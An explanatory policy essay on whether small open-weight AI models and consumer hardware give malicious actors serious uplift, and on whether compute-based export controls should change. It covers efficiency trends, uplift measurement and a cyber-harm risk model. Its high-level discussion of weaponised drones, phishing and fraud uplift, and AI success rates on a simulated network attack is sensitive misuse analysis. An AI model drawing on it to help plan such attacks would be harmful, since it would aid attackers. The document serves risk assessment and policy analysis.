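# Can modest AI and commercial hardware enable serious harm? Misuse risk below the frontier and the thresholds of export controls

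## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Some researchers in AI security hold that modest AI, combined with equipment anyone can buy, already gives malicious people serious help in doing harm. "Modest" means clearly below the frontier, the handful of most capable general-purpose models at any given date. The claim matters for export controls, a government's rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. Governments, especially the United States, have applied their AI controls mainly to the largest models and the fastest chips. If the claim is right, these controls don't cover a good deal of the danger, which raises the question of whether their thresholds should change.

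*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that policy has focused on data centres with thousands of specialised chips and neglected small models that can be downloaded free and run on a home computer or hobby drone. An American seller may need a government licence to ship the data-centre chips abroad. The "mirage" is the belief that security risk grows with the computing power used to train large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper's main counter-example is Ukraine's military, which uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs. These run on small Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200, one of the company's data-centre chips.

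In the law-review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) states the claim more generally, writing that anyone with the necessary engineering knowledge can combine basic open-source models with basic commercial drones to make a potentially lethal tool. The claim depends heavily on that engineering knowledge. Ukraine's success shows that small models can matter in combat, but its military has engineers, suppliers and a war to learn from, so its success is weaker evidence about what a criminal or a small terrorist group could do.

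### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a camera image, into an output, such as an answer or a label. The output depends on the input and on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are a set of anywhere from a few million to more than a trillion numbers. Developers train a model by starting with random parameters and having a computer adjust them in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

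For language models a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Training it costs about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is work for a data centre. A 1,000-token answer from the same model costs about 1.6 × 10¹³, some 45 billion times less, and a good laptop can produce it in a minute or so. A control on training hardware therefore bears on whoever makes a model, and hardly at all on whoever later runs a copy.

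Memory is usually the tighter limit on running a model at home, since the weights have to fit in it. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, sets the bound of "low-compute" AI at 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 60 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each, a technique called quantisation, lowers the model's quality somewhat but shrinks it to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped consumer machine.

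How people access a model matters as much as its size. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately, and no one can recall the copies. According to a commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, someone who has the weights can use the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, and study it to build a competitor. Puri suspects that policing of hosted models, such as OpenAI's closure of accounts that were using its models for cyberattacks, pushes some offenders toward offline models.

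### Dual use and the warning of 2018

A dual-use item has both legitimate civilian uses and military or harmful ones. The U.S. Code contains a version of this definition, in which the second group covers military, terrorist and law-enforcement applications and weapons of mass destruction. The category is very broad. Cremean's examples include crop-monitoring drones that could do reconnaissance and washing machine chips that can end up in weapons. The fact that someone can turn a product into a weapon is not by itself a reason to control it strictly. Cremean gives the standard example of ammonium nitrate, which is used in home-made bombs but is also an ordinary fertiliser traded worldwide.

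*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early statement of the worry that AI could be misused. It grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford, had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI, and looked about five years ahead. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and open them to more people, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. One reason was that a trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and can do it many more times with more copies or computing power. The other was that software spreads easily. Other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks, whereas powerful computers and drones cost money.

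Brundage and colleagues had already made much of the present argument. They pointed to face-detection, navigation and swarming software that anyone could find, and to the cheap hobby drones that the Islamic State had begun using for aerial attacks. But people piloted those drones, and they said explicitly that the threat existed independently of AI. They also knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI. Their work is a fairly good forecast, but it is not evidence that AI has since helped attackers.

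Their proposals show which controls looked possible before any AI-specific chip rules existed. One was "central access", now called hosted access, in which customers use a model over the internet and never receive the underlying code. Another was to monitor the world's computing hardware, somewhat as inspectors monitor fissile material. They asked whether this should include game consoles, which held a large share of the world's computing power. They thought drones were easier to govern than software because one manufacturer, DJI, held about 70% of the consumer market. They advised either avoiding export controls on AI or using them very cautiously, because governments had struggled to control cryptography that way. Like cryptography, AI is intangible, runs on general-purpose machines and has a vast range of legitimate uses.

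### How export control works

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use goods. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes the Commerce system for Congress. An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. For chips, the description includes performance thresholds above which the control applies. The exporter then checks the destination, because the same item may need a licence for one country but not for another. If a licence is needed, officials review the application under a stated policy, which may favour approval or refusal.

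The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones. It changed only the policy for granting licences, not the chips or destinations covered.

Controls can also depend on how a product will be used or who is buying it. According to Fergusson and colleagues, nearly all goods of US origin fall under the Commerce regulations even if they are not on a control list, and the government can refuse a licence for an unlisted product intended for military use or for an organisation known to spread weapons. The first Bush administration turned to these end-use and end-user controls, also called "catch-all" controls, as the Cold War ended and the spread of weapons of mass destruction became the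 main concern. Chip rules can also depend on the buyer. Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz on guidance confirming that sellers of advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going.

An "item" in American export law can be a commodity, software or technology, so export controls could in principle cover a model's weights as well as physical goods. In practice, the controls started with chips and expanded. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes their extension to chipmaking equipment, remote cloud computing and, in 2026, foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. These extensions all concern the high end of the technology. At the lower end, IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* finds consumer graphics chips largely exempt, although some of them suit demanding AI work.

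Gupta and Reddie trace the focus on controlling computing power, or compute, to research results from the late 2010s on. Teams at Baidu and OpenAI found that models improved predictably as developers increased their size, their training data and the compute spent on them, and people came to use compute as a one-number summary of how advanced a model was. In 2020 the policy scholar Ben Buchanan argued that, of AI's three inputs (data, algorithms and compute), compute gave the United States the most leverage, because few places make advanced chips and inspectors can count them. Officials then wrote rules based on compute, including a 2023 executive order with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research, but they reject using it to measure how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon.

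### The argument in five premises

The case for changing export controls on these grounds needs five premises:

1. AI well below the frontier is available to nearly anyone.
2. Combined with commercial hardware, it gives malicious people substantial uplift, meaning that they can do notably more harm than they could with the other tools open to them.
3. The added harm is serious.
4. Present controls do not reach it.
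5. Controls set lower, or aimed elsewhere, would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

Availability is the easiest of these to establish, and it is increasing. Puri compared benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year. But a widely available tool can still add little to an attack. Human pilots flew the Islamic State's drones, so anyone who blames AI for a drone attack has to explain what the AI added. Even when AI does help, the resulting harm can be small, for example if it only saves a fraudster an hour of typing.

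Current export controls fairly clearly miss misuse that requires only a laptop and a free model. That doesn't mean the controls are badly designed. Gupta and Reddie themselves say the chip rules of October 2022 aimed to slow China's military modernisation, and a rule can serve that purpose well while doing nothing about voice-cloning fraud.

The fifth premise could be false even if the first four are true. Cremean nearly holds this combination of views. The note describes the danger of cheap models on cheap drones in strong terms, but concludes that hardware controls bring limited benefits, that many software controls would be ineffective, and that any future ones should be narrow. Cremean thinks export control is impossible for open-source models because anyone can already get them.

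A performance threshold can separate harmful from harmless use only if the harmful use needs more computing power. Puri estimated that several disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns needed less than any of five ordinary jobs: object recognition for self-driving cars, protein-structure prediction, call-centre transcription, spam detection and the training of recommendation systems. A threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block the ordinary jobs too. This complicates the proposal by Gupta and Reddie, who want regular testing of dangerous capabilities and would have the Commerce Department revise its thresholds if a dangerous application turned out to run on mid-range chips. Puri's comparison covers only digital campaigns, though, and it counts against lower performance thresholds, not against controls on end uses or on equipment such as drones.

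American law sets its own tests for the fifth premise. In the statement of policy in the U.S. Code, Congress allows export controls only after fully considering their economic impact, and only to the extent necessary. The purposes it lists include preventing weapons proliferation, terrorism and the disruption of critical infrastructure, but not ordinary fraud. Congress also recognised there that controls generally work less well when one country alone imposes them on items widely available from foreign sources. Since 1969, Fergusson and colleagues note, Congress has told the government to consider whether buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere.

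An imperfect control may still be worth having if it delays people. In another RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently, and that raising the cost of acquisition matters for those close to adopting it. An open-weight model already costs almost nothing to acquire, and an export rule can do little to raise that cost. People still have to get drones and laboratory equipment from a supplier, which fits Sytsma's view that in the long run control depends less on the models than on what people need to cause harm with them.

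## What "modest AI" means: size, training compute and distance from the frontier

The argument's first premise, that AI well below the frontier is available to nearly anyone, is harder to check than it sounds because people use "modest" in different senses. They may mean that a model has few parameters, that its developer used little compute to train it, or that it does worse than the best models at most tasks. Around 2020 these properties usually went together, since the largest models also took the most compute to train and got the best scores. They no longer do, and it is easy to switch from one meaning to another without noticing.

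### Size, compute and capability

A model's parameter count largely determines which machines can run it, its training compute determines who could have made it, and its general capability determines what someone can do with it. Only capability bears directly on harm, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, which helps explain why lawmakers prefer to count the operations used in training.

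A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its largest model of 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so by the formula given earlier (6 × parameters × tokens), its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is less than a twentieth of that size and fits on a laptop, but training it on 15 trillion tokens took 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many.

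Capability has come apart from size even more sharply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing earns about 25%. A few of its entries show the change:

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1,800 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 | 18 |
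| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | 33 | 62 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | July 2025 | 31 | 71 |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | not listed | 85 |

GPT-4 is enormous, and in mid-2023 it was about the best model available. Two years later, a model with less than 1/400 of its parameters scored about twice as high on a science test. A single test doesn't measure general capability, and Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks. Even so, GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model, despite its size.

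General capability is the wrong measure for systems that do only one job. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), gives the example of handwritten digit recognition, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A program that does this cannot write a sentence, but it needs no further improvement at its job. The tiny models that Ukraine's military uses are narrow in the same way. Their success shows little about what a small chatbot could do for a criminal, and a chatbot's poor exam results are no reason to think a program that only recognises vehicles is safe.

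### How capability reaches cheaper machines

Better training methods are the most general cause. Developers find cleaner data, better network designs and better ways of adjusting the parameters, so the same result takes fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. The performance per dollar of machine-learning chips also doubled about every two years. Together these trends cut the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

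Distillation transfers capability from a large model to a small one. A developer has the large model, the "teacher", answer many questions, then trains the small "student" on those answers. The student learns from worked solutions instead of having to extract the same skill from ordinary text. In the table, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47. A Qwen model of the same size scored 62 after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained it on output from DeepSeek's much larger R1. Part of that gain comes from the long reasoning the student writes out before it answers, which takes the user more time but hardly any extra memory for weights. A count of the student's own training compute leaves out the compute that went into the teacher, so it can understate the total compute behind a distilled model.

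The last step is quantisation, which shrinks a 30-billion-parameter model from 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter to 15 at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that Epoch AI prices at under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes of memory, a little over half what the 16-bit version needs. An 8-bit version, at 30 gigabytes, barely fits, and the 4-bit version leaves 17 gigabytes for the working data a model builds up during a conversation. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch's work, the card can handle models of up to about 40 billion parameters, which take 20 gigabytes at 4 bits. GPT-4 at 4 bits would still need 900 gigabytes, or 29 such cards.

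Many newer models also use only some of their parameters at a time. The "A3B" in Qwen3 30B-A3B means about 3 billion are active for each token. All 31 billion still have to fit in memory, but each token takes only as much arithmetic as it would in a model a tenth the size, so even a fairly slow computer can produce text at a usable speed.

### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues set out what falling costs do to the distance between leaders and everyone else. In their model, a developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

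performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(i)).

Both functions improve over time. Reaching a given level of performance requires less investment, so more people can afford it, which is the access effect. A given investment also yields better performance, which is the performance effect. Leaders benefit from this too, and they stay ahead because they invest more. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first among the biggest investors and spread afterwards.

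The speed of the spread depends on how fast algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this across many tests at once. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve in which a score depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. This puts models that never took the same test on one scale, so that one can compare how much compute a given level of capability needed in different years. Their estimate is that the requirement falls about sixfold a year. The time *t* for a tenfold fall then follows from

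6ᵗ = 10, so *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about fifteen months and 10²⁴ in a little over two and a half years. Pilz and colleagues cite a slower rate for image classification, where the compute required halves every nine months. At that pace, a tenfold fall would take two and a half years instead of fifteen months.

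Small developers may also gain less than the average suggests, because many new methods help mainly in large training runs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a network design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵, so a developer with a small budget could copy the design but would miss most of the benefit.

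Leading developers have meanwhile kept increasing their training compute. Compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch's database. If a leading company keeps up that growth while efficiency improves sixfold a year, the effective compute of its training runs, measured in today's operations, grows about 26-fold a year. A developer that uses a constant number of operations gets only the sixfold gain.

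For misuse, though, the leaders' advantage matters only where more capability keeps increasing the harm. Pilz and colleagues note that many applications, such as digit reading, have a performance ceiling, and that smaller actors catch up as the leaders approach it. Some harmful tasks probably have a ceiling too, such as voice cloning, where a better clone adds nothing once the voice is good enough to fool the victim.

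This model is also harder to apply to a person at home because its access effect concerns training, and people with gaming cards almost always download the general-purpose models they run. Training the 8-billion-parameter model above would take about 220 years on a card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. Pilz and colleagues treat the release of parameters as a separate route, which lets others avoid the investment entirely. The availability of modest AI therefore depends on companies with data centres deciding to release their models. Quite a few have done so. The small models in Epoch's data come from Alibaba, Google, LG, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Tencent and others, so new releases would not end if one company stopped.

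### Anthropic's disclosure

Low training compute no longer implies low capability, and the clearest sign of this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is the threshold in the 2023 executive order and in two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The same Chinese account reports that Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without a single training run above 10²⁶. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

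Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, explains part of the gap. According to Kaplan's figures, as given by 机器之心, three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) were equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

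The disclosure advertises Anthropic's efficiency, but it is probably not an attempt to escape regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has since June proposed lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

The word "most" allows for exceptions among the strongest models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, and concluded that agreements based on monitoring compute may fail sooner than expected. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Other companies do seem to use more. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶,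 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although roughly half of the notable models have no estimate.

Training with 10²⁶ operations is modest only by comparison with a legal threshold. The gaming card that would take 220 years to train a small model would take over 30,000 years to perform that many operations. Anthropic also doesn't let people download Claude's weights. The disclosure is good evidence against using training compute as a stand-in for capability, but it does little to show that everyone can obtain dangerous AI.

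### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

Epoch AI has measured that reach by comparing the scores of models that fit on one gaming card with the earlier scores of the best models. It found that the single-card models lagged by 6 to 12 months. In July 2025, for instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75 that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before. By then xAI's Grok 4 had the top score, 87.

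The lag varies with the test. The Longterm Wiki's summary lists 7 months on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 6 months on an index that combines several tests. It lists 12 months on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 12-month figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a small model to a known style of exam more easily than they can make it generally pleasant and useful. Epoch AI says the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than its estimate.

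Its data end in August 2025, and the newer figures cover open-weight models of any size. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for some skills, such as 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

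The best open-weight models can be far too big for a gaming card, however, and shrinking them takes more time. Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about running AI on one's own hardware, that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. Adding the four months by which open models trail the frontier gives 22 months, about twice Epoch's figure. This is one practitioner's forecast and deserves much less weight than a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 lag has held. "Within a year or two" is therefore a safer summary than "within a year".

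Ho and colleagues related their capability scale to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On their trend, the length of task that frontier models can complete grows about 7.6-fold a year. A model twelve months behind the frontier would then manage tasks about an eighth as long as the best model can, and a model six months behind would manage tasks about a third as long.

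Such conversions need caution. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each added point is always the same amount of improvement, as each added degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. If so, statements like "an eighth as capable" have no clear meaning. A lag in months is easier to defend because it only requires knowing when the frontier first reached a given score, though it still depends on the choice of test.

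The first premise still holds. Someone with about $2,500 to spend on a computer can privately run a general-purpose model that scores about as well on tests as the world's best did a year or two earlier. Cheaper computers can run weaker models, and hosted access requires no special computer. Puri notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 costs about a fifteenth of what GPT-4 did in early 2023 and performs as well or better.

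### Can "modest" name a fixed level?

If "modest AI" means AI below the frontier, it doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability, because that level rises as the frontier advances. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2, which is small enough to run on a gaming card, passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 both on GPQA Diamond and in LMArena's rankings. Within a year, the best capability available to anyone had become modest AI. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A twelve-month lag therefore covers a wider gap in capability than it used to, but people using AI that far behind the frontier also gain more capability each year.

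A fixed size or a fixed amount of compute doesn't help much, since both buy more capability each year. One could instead fix the capability itself and ask when it reaches ordinary people. Roughly,

date at home = date at the frontier + lag.

For a harmful task that needs only a certain level of skill, it is more useful to ask how long models on consumer hardware take to match the best models. If the best models could do the task in 2025, and the lag is one to two years, a model running on a gaming card can do it in 2026 or 2027. A study that correctly found small models useless for the task in 2024 would therefore be a poor guide to what they can do now.

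In other tasks an attacker competes with a defender, so a model's distance from the frontier matters as well as how capable it is. For example, a defender with a better model may already have fixed the software flaw an attacker is looking for. Pilz and colleagues suggest using leading models to find weaknesses before people with weaker models can exploit them. They add that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a far better model would not protect anyone.

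## Uplift and serious harm: what they are and how they are measured

The argument's second premise is that modest AI gives malicious people substantial uplift, and its third is that the added harm is serious. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm over a baseline of what they could do with the other tools available. Whether the uplift counts as substantial can depend on which tools the baseline includes.

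Experiments on persuasion are a good example because some of them tested human writing alongside AI writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists one in which AI-written political propaganda shifted readers' views by about 21 percentage points, while real covert propaganda shifted them by 23. The AI text was much more persuasive than no message but no more persuasive than existing propaganda, although it may have been cheaper to produce. In another experiment, on trivia questions, AI did exceed the human baseline, changing people's beliefs by 17 points compared with 9 for human persuaders.

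### Use, knowledge and ratios

A criminal can use AI without gaining much from it, as when a chatbot only saves a fraudster some typing. This distinction between use and uplift matters because evidence of use is much easier to find. Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in cyber operations, but say it is uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or severe overall. They think AI very likely contributed to the recent growth in phishing and deepfakes. They think other causes probably mattered more in the growth of data theft, although some of the attackers would have been unlikely to act without AI.

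A model can also contain dangerous knowledge without making anyone more dangerous. The knowledge may be a web search away, or something else may be the bottleneck, the requirement that limits success even when all the others are met. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this by splitting an attack into stages and multiplying:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

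where each p is the chance of getting through a stage after getting through all the earlier ones. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 50% chance of then getting the materials and a 2% chance of then making the weapon work. The overall chance is 0.5%. An AI that made the planning perfect would raise it to 1%, and no further improvement in planning could raise it any more. Some stages have alternative routes, however. With two independent routes, the chance of getting through is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is higher than the chance on either route alone. An analyst who considers only one route will therefore think the bottleneck tighter than it is.

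In that example the AI doubled the attacker's chance of success, from one in 200 to one in 100. Published results are often ratios of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, lists a computer-based study in which AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate. That could be a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. In either case, the accuracy figures don't measure how often a more accurate novice would succeed in a real attack.

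### Novices, experts and equipment

Uplift to novices adds attempts by people who couldn't have attempted an attack before. With uplift, experts who could already carry out an attack may work faster, fail less often or do more damage each time. Novices far outnumber experts but start with a much lower chance of success. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts on biological and chemical risks still disagree about which group AI helps more. A trial on only students or only trained specialists can't settle how much AI helps the other group.

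AI's contribution to harm is harder to measure when the attacker also uses other equipment. Suppose that an attacker with a hobby drone and an image-recognition model does more damage than an attacker with neither. A human pilot could have done some of that extra damage with the same drone, as the Islamic State's pilots did. Measuring the AI's share requires comparing attackers who have the same drone, some with the model and some without it. When neither the drone nor the model achieves much alone, there is no correct way to divide the extra damage between them. This is less of a problem for export policy. Taking away either one would prevent the extra harm, so a government can control whichever is easier to control.

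### Expected harm

Expected harm puts these considerations into one sum. It is the number of attempts in a year (N), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (p), times the average harm per success (h). With the subscript 1 for a world with the AI and 0 for a world without it,

added expected harm = N₁·p₁·h₁ − N₀·p₀·h₀.

In an invented case of fraud, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. With AI they make 3,000 attempts and 1.5% succeed. Successes rise from 10 to 45 and losses from $500,000 to $2.25 million, so the AI adds $1.75 million a year in losses. The extra attempts alone would have added $1 million, and the better success rate alone $250,000. The remaining $500,000 comes from applying the better success rate to the extra attempts. A study that measured only how convincing the AI's messages were would therefore miss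 most of the harm.

Suppose a hypothetical disaster would cost $100 billion, and AI raises its chance in any year from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Expected harm then rises from $1 million a year to $2 million. By the formula alone, the AI's added $1 million a year makes this a smaller problem than the fraud.

Few people would treat the two cases alike, and with good reason. The fraud estimate can be checked, since a year of bank records would show whether there were 10 successes or 45. No one could observe a disaster's frequency rising from once in 100,000 years to once in 50,000, so that estimate is pure judgement, and an error that looks small can greatly change the expected harm. If the AI added 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of disaster, it would add $100 million to the expected yearly harm. People can also recover from fraud and learn from it. Banks can compensate victims and change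 their procedures as losses mount, but a disaster may kill people and may allow no second attempt at prevention.

A cautious government could reasonably spend more than $1 million a year to avoid the extra disaster risk, but it would still need some limit. A rule that cost the economy $10 billion a year would be very hard to justify on these numbers.

Harm can be serious because a single event is very large or because many small events add up. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take the first approach, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The invented fraud would never meet that threshold. At a thousand times the scale it would cost $1.75 billion a year, which most people would call serious, but each individual fraud would still be far too small.

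### Trials, benchmarks, experts and incident records

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers give one group of people an AI system and another group only a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, and compare how well the two groups do a task. When the task is dangerous, researchers usually have to substitute a harmless one of similar difficulty.

The most common mistake in reading trials is to take "no significant effect" to mean "no effect". Suppose an AI really doubled people's success rate from 10% to 20%. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance. The trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* include some with 8, 10 and 30 participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*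 (2025) acknowledges that such studies will mostly be too small for real statistical power, and proposes weighing what researchers observe alongside the numbers.

Contamination also biases trials toward finding no uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these tests, warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI after hours, and that search engines now have AI built in. Either would improve the control group's results and shrink the measured difference.

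Benchmarks are cheaper because they test the model without human participants. A high score doesn't show that a model can do a whole job, though it is often read that way. In 2025 one AI system placed in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Bengio and colleagues describe errors in both directions. A model may score too high because its training data included the test questions, or because multiple-choice answers allow shortcuts. It may score too low because it gets stuck where a human partner could easily have helped, because the testers gave it inadequate tools, or because it performs worse when tested than in use.

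Where there are neither trials nor good benchmarks, researchers ask experts. A common method is the Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The resulting agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. For cyberattacks, experts can compare their estimates with breach reports and lists of known software flaws. For large biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues point out, there is almost nothing to compare them with, and even careful questioning cannot validate an estimate against attacks that have never happened.

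Incident records describe real harm, but they are poor evidence of its size or cause. Victims of fraud often don't report it because they are embarrassed. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with losses of $16.6 billion, while one recent estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year. Underreporting explains only part of the gap, because the second figure is global and includes spending on defence. The number of recorded AI incidents may rise because AI is causing more harm, because criminals have switched tools, or because investigators have become better at spotting AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that these records are rarely enough to say with confidence that AI caused a trend.

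### A risk model in detail

Quantitative risk models combine all these kinds of evidence. The model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the formula above to actual systems. Anterola and colleagues wanted a common scale for the danger thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each written in their own terms. Their six-step method, which comes from the organisation SaferAI, is to define scenarios, build a risk model, estimate harm without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, estimate the uplift, and add everything up.

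For cyberattacks they defined ten pathways, sorted by the attacker's skill from beginners to national intelligence services. They took the $500 billion estimate as the yearly harm without AI and divided it among the pathways. Then they assumed, for each pathway, how many extra attempts a publicly available AI would cause and how often those would succeed. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Success without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success of extra attempts | Added harm |
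|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account theft by phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Fraud by business email | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |

The 60% in the third row comes from a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps from start to finish. The attack was chosen as a benchmark because the indicator had to be one that models had not yet mastered, that outsiders had checked and that bore directly on risk. A popular set of hacking exercises was rejected because models already solved about 93% of it. On the simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview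 completed 6 of 10. The third row uses the Mythos Preview result directly as a 60% chance of success against large companies.

The ten pathways add up to $67.9 billion a year for a model like Mythos Preview with public hosted access. The total doubles to about $136 billion with open weights, since users could copy the model and remove its safeguards. It would fall to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers had access.

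These totals deserve little trust because, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, nearly every input except the $500 billion and the benchmark results is their own assumption, including the doubling for open weights. Their inference from benchmark results to risk is especially weak. When they instead multiplied the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%, about a seventh of the benchmark's 60%. Using 8.4% would cut the estimated added harm from the two pathways that depend on the benchmark from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

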